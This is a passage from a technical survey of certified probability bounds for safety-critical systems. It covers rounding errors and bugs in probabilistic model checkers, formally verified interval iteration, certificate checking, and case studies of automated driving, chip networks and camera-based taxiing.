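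Time-varying polynomials can have a lower degree than a single polynomial because each one covers less. In a three-dimensional aircraft model, a single polynomial gave no useful bound at degree 20, but at degree 24 it certified a 90% chance of eventual success in about seven minutes. Time-varying polynomials of degree 6 certified a 98% chance in 69 seconds. A general polynomial in three variables has 2,925 coefficients at degree 24 and only 84 at degree 6.

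This paper gives simulated probabilities alongside many of its bounds, which most papers in this area do not. The table shows the results without a time limit. None of these systems has a neural-network controller, and the disturbances are normally distributed. In the last row, the method produced a linear controller together with the certificate.

| System | State dimensions | Certified success | Simulated success | Failure bound ÷ simulated failure rate | Time |
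|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction map 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.3 | 89 s |
| Temperatures of two rooms | 2 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 9 min |
| Temperatures of three rooms | 3 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 100 min |
| Aircraft | 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | unclear | 5 min |
| Contraction map 2, designed controller | 2 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 18 min |

These bounds are tight, although the ratios are rough. The first simulation had 1,000 runs, so the true risk is between about 2.8% and 5.2%, and the ratio is between about 1 and 1.8. For the aircraft, both probabilities round to 0.99, so the two risks could differ by a factor of three.

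The certified bounds are also far from guaranteeing a one-in-a-million risk. Apart from some bounds for one-dimensional systems that round to 1.00, no certified probability is above 0.99. The results are printed to only two decimals, which couldn't show a smaller risk, but the method itself makes small risks hard to certify because every permitted error directly reduces the guarantee. To certify a risk of 10⁻⁶, the total error would have to stay below 10⁻⁶, however many steps there are.

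Mazouz and colleagues also tested the conditions of Žikelić and colleagues with polynomials instead of networks. On one version of the first contraction map, degree-24 polynomials certified only 54% under those conditions, while Mazouz and colleagues' own conditions for a single time-independent polynomial certified 97% in about the same time. Much of the original method's success may therefore come from the flexibility of neural networks.

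### Five dimensions and beyond

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training certificates for continuous-time systems without a separate verifier. The method divides the state space into cells and computes the largest amount by which the certificate could violate each condition in each cell. Training minimises the sum of these amounts, and if the sum reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. The method splits the cells with the largest violations and merges others to limit the number of cells. It can also train a neural controller alongside the certificate.

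This approach reaches its practical limit at around five dimensions, one more than the drone has. The bound is again 1 − 1/β, but the network represents V itself, not its logarithm. A guarantee of 99.9999% would therefore require the network's output to rise to a million, with the same steep slopes that limited earlier methods. The three-dimensional triple integrator thus appears to be the highest-dimensional system for which anyone has reported a certified failure bound of 10⁻⁶ with a neural-network controller.

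For systems with at least ten dimensions, Kong and colleagues check the conditions only at randomly sampled states. They can then state with high confidence that the conditions hold in all but a small part of the state space. This is not a certified bound, because the samples might be unrepresentative and because most runs could pass through a region where the conditions fail, even if it makes up only a millionth of the state space. The certificate would then give no guarantee.

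Reinforcement learning may reduce the work of finding certificates. Many of its algorithms estimate a value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that with a suitable reward, subtracting this function from a constant produces a valid supermartingale certificate. Training the controller would then also produce a candidate certificate, which would only need to be checked.

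The theorem covers continuous systems, but the experiments use small grid worlds with finitely many states. The theorem also applies only to properties that hold with probability 1, so it can't certify that a risk is below 10⁻⁶ when the true risk is 10⁻⁷. For tasks like the triple integrator, where a good controller may never fail, a proof that the controller succeeds with probability 1 would be stronger than a bound of 10⁻⁶ on the risk of failure.

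Such a certificate could be hard to check on a grid if the goal is far away. The theorem guarantees a decrease of at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ per step, where H is the largest expected number of steps to the rewarded states. With γ = 0.99, this minimum is 0.0037 for H = 100 but only 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ for H = 1,000. The actual decrease may be larger, but where it is close to the minimum, the verifier would again need extremely small cells.

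## Tests of whether certified bounds are correct

A bound that a tool reports as certified can still be wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues name four possible causes: programming mistakes, algorithms wrongly believed to be sound by their designers, rounding errors, and faults in outside software such as linear programming solvers. Competitions catch some of these errors, but only where a reliable reference value exists. Hartmanns explains in *Competing with Probabilities* (2021) that QComp 2020 required simulators to use a method with a guaranteed error probability but did not test whether their results met that guarantee. More targeted tests run tools on a model with a known exact answer, or compare the guaranteed intervals that two tools give for the same question.

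### A threshold question that sound algorithms got wrong

In 2021, Hartmanns built a small test model based on an example from Wimmer (2008), who noted that PRISM and other leading model checkers of the time used inexact arithmetic. The maximum probability of reaching the target in this model is ½ + γ³, which is ½ + 10⁻¹⁸ when γ = 10⁻⁶.

Model checkers usually store probabilities as 64-bit double-precision numbers, or doubles. Hartmanns tested three tools on whether a probability is at most ½. The correct answer is no, because the true value is slightly above ½. But neighbouring doubles just above ½ are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the double nearest to the true value is ½ itself.

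| Tool | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM 4.7 | default (unsound stopping rule) | yes (wrong) |
| PRISM 4.7 | interval iteration, ε of 10⁻¹¹ or more | no (correct) |
| PRISM 4.7 | interval iteration, ε of 10⁻¹² or less | yes (wrong) |
| PRISM 4.7 | exact | no (correct) |
| Storm 1.6.4 | default | yes (wrong) |
| Storm 1.6.4 | sound | yes (wrong) |
| Storm 1.6.4 | exact | no (correct) |
| mcsta 3.1 | interval iteration | yes (wrong) |
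| mcsta 3.1 | sound value iteration, optimistic value iteration or linear programming | yes (wrong) |

With interval iteration, mcsta also printed the bounds [0.5, 0.5], which exclude the true value even though a width of zero would normally indicate an exact result.

PRISM probably answered correctly with a looser ε by luck. The upper bound in this model probably falls in steps, from ½ + 10⁻⁶ to ½ + 10⁻¹² and then to ½ + 10⁻¹⁸. With ε = 10⁻¹¹, PRISM can stop at ½ + 10⁻¹², which is above the threshold, so it answers "no". With ε = 10⁻¹², it needs another step, and rounding then turns the upper bound into exactly ½. In that case, PRISM with the looser setting would also have answered "no" had the true probability been slightly below ½.

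A longer number format only moves the problem to smaller differences. The 80-bit format that many processors support can distinguish ½ + 10⁻¹⁸ from ½, but not ½ + 10⁻²⁴. These differences can arise without tiny inputs, since a longer chain with γ = 0.1 can have a probability of ½ + γ¹⁸ = ½ + 10⁻¹⁸. Hartmanns points out that such chains are not unusual in communication protocols that retry a limited number of times.

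### Rounding and a one-in-a-million risk

Errors of this kind are usually negligible for a risk near 10⁻⁶. Doubles of that size are only about 2 × 10⁻²² apart, and no engineering decision depends on whether a risk exceeds its limit by so little. Errors also accumulate slowly, because interval iteration only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers, and rounding changes each result by at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its value. At four operations per round, the 263 rounds for the pump can shift its risk by about one part in 10¹³. Even the 23 million rounds needed for the two-armed chain could shift a bound by only about one part in 10⁸.

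Rounding contributed to mcsta's nine wrong answers in the floating-point track of QComp 2020, where the permitted relative error was 10⁻¹⁴. mcsta ran value iteration until the stored numbers stopped changing, but in those nine instances they stopped too far from the true value. On a model whose error shrinks by only a millionth per iteration, the numbers can stop changing while the relative error is still about 10⁻¹⁰, which is ten thousand times the track's tolerance but too small to affect most safety decisions.

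Probabilities very close to 1 are more dangerous. Suppose a component fails with probability 10⁻¹⁷ per millisecond, or about 10⁻⁶ over three years. The double nearest to its probability of surviving a millisecond is exactly 1. A tool that calculates the failure probability by subtracting this number from 1 gets 0, which would mean that the component can never fail.

A small error can also have a large effect if one threshold question contains another. An engineer might ask for the probability of ever entering a state from which the risk of failure exceeds 10⁻⁶. If the risk from some state is almost exactly 10⁻⁶, rounding can put that state on the wrong side of the limit. If the system always passes through that state, the overall answer could change from 0 to 1.

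### Guaranteed intervals that contradict each other

Programming mistakes and differences between versions of a model can cause much larger errors. Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI's bounds with those from an older tool by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, which is also meant to produce guaranteed intervals. On four of the 18 queries, the two tools' intervals do not overlap.

| Program and query | Older tool | GuBPI |
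|---|---|---|
| ex-book-s, first query | [0.6633, 0.7234] | [0.7417, 0.7418] |
| ex-book-s, second query | [0.3365, 0.3848] | [0.4137, 0.4138] |
| ex-ckd-epi-s, first query | [0.5515, 0.5632] | [0.0003, 0.0004] |
| ex-ckd-epi-s, second query | [0.3019, 0.3149] | [0.0003, 0.0004] |

Beutner and colleagues mark only the last three rows as contradictions, although the intervals in the first row are disjoint too. They checked the contradictions with a million simulated runs, and the results fell within GuBPI's intervals and outside the older tool's.

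For the second query on ex-book-s, a million runs give the probability to within about 0.001. That is not precise enough to confirm GuBPI's fourth decimal place, but the older interval ends nearly 60 standard errors below GuBPI's, so sampling error cannot explain the disagreement. The older tool may have a bug, or the two teams may have analysed different versions of the program or the query. If the versions differed, a simulation of GuBPI's version would support GuBPI's answer without showing that the older tool was wrong about its own. Either explanation would fit the gap between 0.55 and 0.0004.

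If the dispute were between risks of 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶, a million runs would be too few to settle it.

Published algorithms can also contain mistakes that few benchmarks expose. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the original description of sound value iteration has a subtle omission, which causes trouble on only one of the 78 models in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set. They also found that mcsta's version of interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs.

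### Rounding in a safe direction

Processors normally round each result to the nearest number they can represent, but they can also round every result down or every result up. Hartmanns used this option, called directed rounding, to make interval iteration safe:

1. Store two versions of each transition probability, one rounded down and one rounded up. Even 1/10 has no exact representation as a double.
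2. Use the lower versions to update the lower bounds, and round every operation down.
3. Use the upper versions to update the upper bounds, and round every operation up.
4. Round the gap between the bounds up when deciding whether to stop, so that the tool never stops too early.
5. If a round changes none of the bounds, stop and report the interval, even if it is wider than the user requested.

In the example with a true value of ½ + 10⁻¹⁸, the lower bound would then be at most ½ and the upper bound at least ½ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. This interval contains the true value, and a tool that compared both ends with the threshold would answer "unknown".

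The technique is hard to program. Java, C# and Python offer no control over the direction of rounding. C does, but the widely used GCC compiler may calculate an expression once and reuse the result after the direction has changed. On older processors, the direction is a single setting for all operations, and every switch takes extra instructions. Hartmanns therefore proposed a variant that updates all the lower bounds before the upper ones, which requires only two switches per iteration. The newer AVX-512 instructions avoid switching because each one specifies its own direction.

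Safe rounding adds little to measured running times. Kohlen and colleagues compared their own program, which uses directed rounding, with an ordinary C# version and a hand-written C version that also rounds safely, and found similar running times on 49 benchmark instances. The difference in programming language could hide part of the slowdown, but results for Storm also suggest that it is small. *Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), the conference version of Chatterjee and colleagues' paper, reports that Storm's interval iteration failed to finish within 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory on 51 of 447 instances with either kind of rounding.

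### An implementation proved correct

Directed rounding prevents rounding errors from invalidating a bound, but programming mistakes can still do so. Kohlen and colleagues addressed such mistakes with Isabelle, a proof assistant in which people supply the main steps of a proof and a small core program checks every inference.

They proved two main results about interval iteration. The first is that its bounds converge to the true probability in exact arithmetic. Let η be the smallest transition probability in the model and I the number of steps within which the system can reach an end state from any state under any strategy. After k × I rounds, the bounds are at most (1 − ηᴵ)ᵏ apart. For the pump, η is 0.0001 and I is 1, so the theorem guarantees a width of 10⁻⁶ after about 138,000 rounds, although 132 are enough.

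The second result is a proof that, for any valid MDP, the program returns a lower and an upper bound on each state's true probability. The proof extends down to the program's code in LLVM, a low-level language that a standard compiler translates into machine instructions. Kohlen and colleagues proved that every stored number starts on the correct side of the real number it represents and that every operation keeps it there, so they did not have to calculate how large the rounding errors could become.

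The second theorem does not cover tightness, so Kohlen and colleagues tested convergence experimentally on instances with one million to 100 million states. The bounds came within 10⁻⁶ of each other in all 49 cases, and each run took less than ten minutes, excluding the time to build the model. The number of rounds was the same as with ordinary rounding except on Haddad and Monmege's slow chain. Memory use was about 20% higher than for the C# version.

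The target in these tests was the absolute width of the proven bounds, so the tests don't show how tight the bounds would be for a rare event. Doubles keep their relative precision for small numbers, so it should also be possible to limit the ratio between the upper and lower bounds for most models.

Several steps that come before the verified program are still unproved. mcsta's parser and the code that builds the MDP could produce the wrong model. The preprocessing is only partly verified, because mcsta has verified code for finding end components but not for merging them. Kohlen and colleagues did prove that the merging is mathematically correct.

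A small piece of unverified code also converts the transition probabilities. mcsta stores each one as a fraction of two 64-bit integers, and the code converts both to doubles before dividing. Doubles cannot represent every integer above about nine quadrillion. With ordinary rounding, the fraction 999,999,999,999,999,999/10¹⁸ would become exactly 1, even when the code needs a lower bound. Such long fractions are unusual, but for the guarantee to cover them, this step would have to round in the direction that keeps each bound valid.

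### Results that a separate program can check

A tool can also output a certificate, which lets users check the bounds without trusting the program that found them. Chatterjee and colleagues added this feature to Storm and used Isabelle to produce a separate checker that is proved correct. The checker uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Checking certificates during development exposed several bugs in Storm's new code.

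Models without choices use the same checks as the pump example. In models with choices, lower bounds on the largest probability need an additional restriction. Suppose the operator can switch between the main pump and the harmless test mode, and someone claims that the largest risk from each is 1. The averages don't refute this claim, because switching always leads to another state with a claimed risk of 1. The certificate must also give each state's distance to failure, counting only actions that support its claimed risk. The only such action is switching, so each state would have to be one step further from failure than the other. No finite distances satisfy this, so the checker rejects the claim.

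A certificate for both bounds contains two probabilities and one distance per state. At eight bytes per number, that would be 24 MB for a million states. The checker must also read the model, which would take about 48 MB with four transitions per state. Certificates from exact algorithms can be larger because they contain long fractions.

Storm tried to produce certificates for 447 instances, some of which concern expected rewards, with a relative difference of at most 10⁻⁶ between the bounds in every state. The conference version gives these totals:

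| Method | Valid certificate | Invalid certificate | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration, ordinary rounding | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, directed rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, smoothing | 340 | 35 | 72 |
| Interval iteration, directed rounding and smoothing | 338 | 44 | 65 |

Bounds may contain the true value even when their certificate is invalid. Near the end of the computation, a state's number and the average one step later are almost equal, so an error in the last digit can put them in the wrong order and invalidate the certificate. Smoothing reduces this problem by moving each number only part of the way towards its new average, which leaves a margin for rounding errors. The table shows the result of moving each number a tenth of the way, or 95% of the way when smoothing is combined with directed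 rounding.

Exact policy iteration and the combined method succeed on different models, and at least one of them produced a valid certificate for 396 of the 447 instances. For these, a user can independently check the bounds, whose ratio is about 1.000001. Producing a certificate usually took no more than twice as long as ordinary model checking with the exact method, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with the combined method.

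Model size is the main limit. Storm usually produced a certificate within a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually ran out of time for models with more than ten million. The checker needed a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for up to about a million. It spent much of this time reading the files, so a more compact format would help. The verified version of interval iteration handles larger models, but certificates let developers change their algorithms without redoing a proof.

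These certificates cover events without a time limit, not the time-limited events in continuous-time chains that STAMINA analyses. Chatterjee and colleagues have not verified the software that builds the MDP from the user's description or the code that reads the files. A translation error, like the one behind the wrong reference value in QComp 2019, could therefore go undetected by both the checker and the verified program, and the resulting bounds would be correct for the wrong model.

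## Case studies of realistic systems

Case studies apply the tools described so far to models of cars, chips and airplanes. The smallest risks they report, down to about 10⁻⁸, come from fault trees. Models of vehicles that steer by camera usually give failure probabilities of several percent or more. In both groups, uncertainty about the model's input values tends to matter more than the solver's error.

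### Fault trees for automated driving

A fault tree has basic events at the bottom, such as the failure of a sensor, each with its own failure rate. Gates above them specify which combinations make the system fail. An AND gate fails if all its inputs fail, and an OR gate fails if any of them does. Dynamic fault trees, the kind Storm analyses here, add gates for the order of failures and for spare parts that fail less often until the system needs them. Storm turns the tree into a continuous-time Markov chain whose states record which parts have failed.

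Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues worked with BMW to model the computers that guide an automated car (*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, 2019). One block of software perceives the surroundings, a second plans a path, and a third controls the engine and brakes. The study compares eight designs that back up these blocks in different ways, using fault trees with up to 305 elements. In a degraded state, the car still drives safely but with reduced functions.

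| Design | States | Average failure probability per hour | Probability of degrading within 10,000 hours, then failing within one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parallel paths with a voter | 5,377 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | – |
| Normal path and safety path, several computers | 5,953 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Normal path and safety path, one computer | 193 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| Main path and standby path | 385 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
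| Normal path and safety path, eight computers and more sensors | 5,179,105 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The entry of 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ is approximately the product of two probabilities. That design has about a 4% chance of degrading within 10,000 hours, and a degraded car then has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing within the next hour. The single-computer design has a zero in the last column because it fails without ever degrading.

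Storm analysed the complete Markov chain for each design, so these results contain no sampling error, but the tables include no numerical error bounds. On a laptop, the four smaller models in the table took about half a second or less to build. The largest took 34 minutes to build. Computing its failure probability took another 83 seconds, and computing its figure in the last column took a further 49 minutes.

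Ghadhab and colleagues also obtained certified bounds for the largest model by truncation, much as STAMINA does. They report computing the reliability to a relative error of 1% in 12 seconds, with only 206,410 states. The reliability over 10,000 hours is about 0.983, and 1% of that is almost one percentage point. If the error is relative to the reliability, as the wording suggests, the bounds on the 1.7% failure probability could differ by a factor of about two. If it is relative to the failure probability, that factor is about 1.01.

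The failure rates are placeholders, and Ghadhab and colleagues stress that they do not describe any actual BMW system. Each sensor, actuator and ordinary control unit has a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The model leaves out software faults and assumes that a brief hardware fault either causes an immediate failure or disappears before anything else goes wrong.

With these rates, no design comes near 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour, the limit at the strictest level of the automotive standard ISO 26262. The car needs all four of its actuators, which together fail 4 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, so no arrangement of the computers could meet the limit. The results are enough to rank the designs under shared assumptions, but a safety case for a real car would need measured rates.

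### Why fault trees reach small probabilities

A fault-tree solver only has to combine probabilities that are already small. For example, if two computers fail independently, each at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability that both fail during a one-hour trip is about 10⁻¹⁰. A verifier for a neural-network controller has to prove that the probability of failure is small even though disturbances are large and frequent.

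Fault trees are also discrete. Each part either works or has failed, so the tool needs no grid over positions and speeds, and no bound on how much the risk varies within a cell. Many failures require only a few events, which keeps the relevant part of the chain small.

This also limits what the result means. A calculated risk of 10⁻⁸ is only as reliable as the failure rates and the list of causes in the tree. Suppose two redundant parts each fail with a probability known only to lie between 0.0005 and 0.002. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail lies between

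0.0005² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.002² = 4 × 10⁻⁶.

A more exact solver would not reduce the ratio of 16, and nobody can tell whether the system meets a threshold of one in a million. With three such parts, the ratio would be 64.

The independence assumption can matter even more. Without it, the probability that both parts fail could be anything from 0 to 0.002. Suppose each part fails with probability exactly 0.001, but 5% of those failures have a cause that disables both parts, such as a power cut or a design mistake. Both parts then fail with probability about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 50 times the result for independent parts. To keep the joint probability below 2 × 10⁻⁶, no more than about one failure in a thousand could have a shared cause, and few organisations have enough failure data to establish that.

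A fault tree can include known shared causes of failure. In the BMW study, moving the normal path and the safety path from several computers to one raised the failure probability sixfold. But the study excludes software faults, so it omits shared causes such as a programming mistake in two copies of the same software.

### Errors in the structure of the model

Two studies of networks-on-chip show that the structure of a model can also be wrong. These networks pass packets of data between the parts of a computer chip through a grid of routers. Sudden changes in traffic disturb the power supply, which can corrupt or delay data.

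*Probabilistic Verification for Reliability of a Two-by-Two Network-on-Chip System* (Roberts, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) models a grid of four routers, each with three buffers that hold up to four packets apiece. Each new packet has three possible destinations, so adding one at every router multiplies the number of combinations by 81. The detailed model ran out of memory after four or five clock cycles, before the first disturbance could occur.

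They made the model smaller by choosing a packet's direction only when a router needs it and by storing the number of packets in each buffer instead of their contents. The number of states then grew polynomially with the number of cycles rather than exponentially. They had not yet proved that delaying the choice preserves the probabilities, but the smaller model's results agreed with those of the more detailed models for as many cycles as the detailed models could run.

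In *Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems*, Waddoups, Boe and colleagues (2025) built a new model from interchangeable routers and got quite different results from the 2021 model. They traced the disagreement to two causes: their own model generated no packets in the first clock cycle, and the 2021 model let a router deliver only one packet per cycle to its attached processor, even if two arrived together. After they changed both models, the results matched.

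The second difference may not be a mistake, because the processor's capacity is unknown at this stage of design. Waddoups and colleagues assumed the processor can accept several packets at once. Certified bounds for the two original models could therefore both have been correct even though the models described different chips, and checking the bounds would not have revealed the difference.

For the new four-router model, the model checker mcsta explored 3,446,073 states in ten and a half minutes. It proved that buffers never overflow and that no channel carries two packets in one cycle. Both are yes-or-no properties rather than probabilities. The check of a nine-router grid ran out of memory on a machine with 132 GB.

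The probabilities of disturbances are statistical estimates from simulation, with 95% confidence intervals. For 64 routers, the simulator took 5 minutes for one type of disturbance and 21 minutes for the other. Disturbances are common, with 20 or more likely within the first three clock cycles. The model counts cycles in which a router is very busy or its activity changes abruptly, rather than failures. Waddoups and colleagues warn that these counts do not translate directly into measured electrical noise.

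ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of a possible mid-air collision. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) analyses neural networks trained on a logic loosely modelled on ACAS X. The unsafe event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The paper models encounters as a Markov decision process with one-second steps, linear equations of motion and assumed probability distributions for both aircraft's accelerations. The guarantees hold only if the accelerations follow those distributions.

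*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X itself lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by between 17% and 54% compared with the older system, TCAS, depending on the set of encounters used. These figures are not certified bounds.

### Steering an airplane by camera

TaxiNet is a neural network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that keeps airplanes on the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image, it estimates the airplane's distance from the line and its heading. No verifier can treat every possible image of an airport, so Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. The method works as follows:

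1. Divide the airplane's situation into five positions and three headings, which gives 15 combinations.
2. Run the network on 11,108 labelled images and count how often it mistakes one position or heading for another.
3. Use these frequencies as transition probabilities in a Markov chain, together with simple rules for the controller and the airplane's movement.
4. Compute the probability that the airplane leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35 degrees.

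The size of the network no longer matters, and PRISM takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. But the error rates are large. The network identifies the correct position in 62% of images and the correct heading in 70%.

The published model is small enough to work through a few steps by hand. An airplane that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead turns right unnecessarily with probability 0.27, mainly because the network misreads its heading. It then turns right again at the next step with probability 0.037, which takes it past the permitted angle. The risk of turning too far within two steps is therefore about 1%. In the same model, the risk of leaving the taxiway within three steps is 0.9%.

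Better networks would reduce these risks, but limited data would still make it hard to certify that a risk is very small. In 2,101 test images with one heading, TaxiNet never mistook that heading for the opposite one, so the model assigns this mistake a probability of zero. At 95% confidence, the data show only that the probability is below 0.14%. Showing that the probability is below one in a million would take about three million images without such a mistake, for that heading alone.

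Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the final probabilities. Within two hours, FACT could handle horizons only up to four, and only after they removed every transition that did not appear in the test images. On a smaller case that FACT could handle with or without these transitions, removing them hardly changed the interval and cut the time from 141 to 6 seconds.

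A second version of the system checks each image for signs that the network will misread it, takes another image if the check fails, and gives up after ten failures in a row. About 18% of images fail, so ten independent failures have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the probability of giving up as on the order of 10⁻⁶, but the printed rates imply about 10⁻⁷ for the four readings in that analysis. FACT's intervals for this probability did not grow steadily with the confidence level, and the researchers suspect numerical trouble in the optimiser.

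Whether the images are independent matters far more here than the numerical problems. Images taken moments apart usually show the same light and weather. In the extreme case where 18% of taxi runs take place in light that makes every image fail, the probability of ten failures in a row is 18%, about five million times what it would be if the images were independent.

### Light that stays the same

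Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of lighting on the same network in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. The network estimates the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They built a separate table of error rates for each lighting condition and computed the failure probability over two periods of 20 steps. The figures below are the worst cases among starting conditions that put the airplane in the stated position at least 90% of the time.

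| Lighting | Start on the centre line, pointing straight | Start on the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Chosen at random at every step | 0.307 | 0.399 |

The last row is for a single table covering all images, as in the earlier study. For an airplane that starts on the centre line, the estimate from this table is ten times too high in constant bright light and little more than half the correct value in constant darkness. It may be reasonable as an average over many days.

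Apart from numerical error, these results are exact for the estimated error rates, but they don't account for the uncertainty from estimating those rates on a finite set of images. Watson and colleagues needed 80 seconds to summarise each lighting condition and could then combine the summaries in any order almost instantly. They also proved a rule for conditions that change unpredictably. If each period starts from suitable conditions, preserves them and has a failure probability of at most ε, then k periods have a failure probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For a total risk of 10⁻⁶ over 100 periods, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁸.

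The second case is a simulated model race car that senses the track with a laser scanner. There are at most 61,200 combinations of position, heading and elapsed time. For a car that usually starts in the middle of the track, the probability of failure is up to 34% over four left turns in a row and up to 7% over four right turns. The table lists 0.00 for four straight sections, but that could mean any probability below 0.005, so it doesn't show that the risk is as low as one in a million.

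### Putting the uncertainty into the model

Transition probabilities in an interval MDP can be intervals, so the final bound can reflect uncertainty about the inputs. For the two redundant parts, the result would be [2.5 × 10⁻⁷, 4 × 10⁻⁶] instead of a single number.

The result can be wider than necessary, because an interval MDP usually lets an unknown probability take a different value each time it occurs. Suppose a coin shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Two tosses then give exactly one head with a probability between 0.48 and 0.50. An interval model in which the probability for the second toss can depend on the result of the first gives [0.4, 0.6], which is still sound but ten times as wide.

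Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, tested how much widening a realistic perception system needs. Their car must stop for an obstacle that it detects with YOLO11, a widely used object-detection network, in the driving simulator CARLA. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and allowed for two kinds of uncertainty in each bin:

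1. A Clopper–Pearson interval covers the sampling error in the average detection probability. Each interval has a higher confidence level than the final result, so that all of them together reach the desired level.
2. An extra margin covers the change in detection probability from one end of the bin to the other. A smooth curve fitted to all the data supplies an estimate of this change.

The data came from 500 simulated approaches with 181,000 detection results. In another 500 runs, which started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times, giving a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the crash probability. Without any allowance for uncertainty, the model's range for the probability of safety never contained the simulated value. With only the first allowance, the range contained that value for narrow bins but not for wide ones. With both, it contained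 the whole confidence interval at every bin width tested.

Cleaveland and colleagues plot the resulting ranges without printing their widths, but a rough calculation shows where the widening comes from. They also tested an artificial detector whose success rate falls along a known curve and is 50% at 35 metres. Combining this curve with as much data as in the CARLA test, spread evenly over 210 metres, gives the following margins at 35 metres for an overall confidence of 95%:

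| Bin width | Sampling error | Change within the bin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | ±0.025 | ±0.124 | ±0.15 |
| 1 m | ±0.063 | ±0.025 | ±0.09 |
| 0.5 m | ±0.093 | ±0.013 | ±0.11 |

Narrower bins reduce the change within each bin but leave less data in each. The best total margin is about nine percentage points. The relative uncertainty grows when a failure requires several missed detections. If the car crashes after ten independent misses, a detection probability of 0.5 gives a crash probability of about 0.001. A range of 0.41 to 0.59 gives bounds of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.1 × 10⁻³, a ratio of nearly 40.

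Even these intervals may be too narrow. The Clopper–Pearson formula requires independent observations, but the 181,000 results come from only 500 approaches, and successive images from one approach look alike. The guarantee also assumes that the fitted curve does not underestimate the change within a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their case studies and leave the theory behind it to future work.

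When the intervals are estimated from data, the bound is guaranteed only at the intervals' confidence level, for example 95%. If the true error rates lie outside the intervals, the bound guarantees nothing. A proof that the risk is below 10⁻⁶ within the intervals is therefore weaker than a certified bound for a fully known model.

The confidence level also applies only to the conditions in which the developers collected the data. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a check for new environments. They use data from the new environment to calculate a posterior distribution over its error rates, then find the probability that these rates lie within the original intervals. The original bound applies to the new environment with that probability, so developers don't need to rebuild the model. In tests on an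 artificial navigation task and a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images, this probability reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

Interval models can also help prevent failures while a system is running. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses one to track which states are consistent with the sensor readings so far, and blocks any action whose guaranteed probability of staying safe is too low. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and again depends on the true error rates lying within the estimated intervals. In four case studies, the method improved safety over existing methods.
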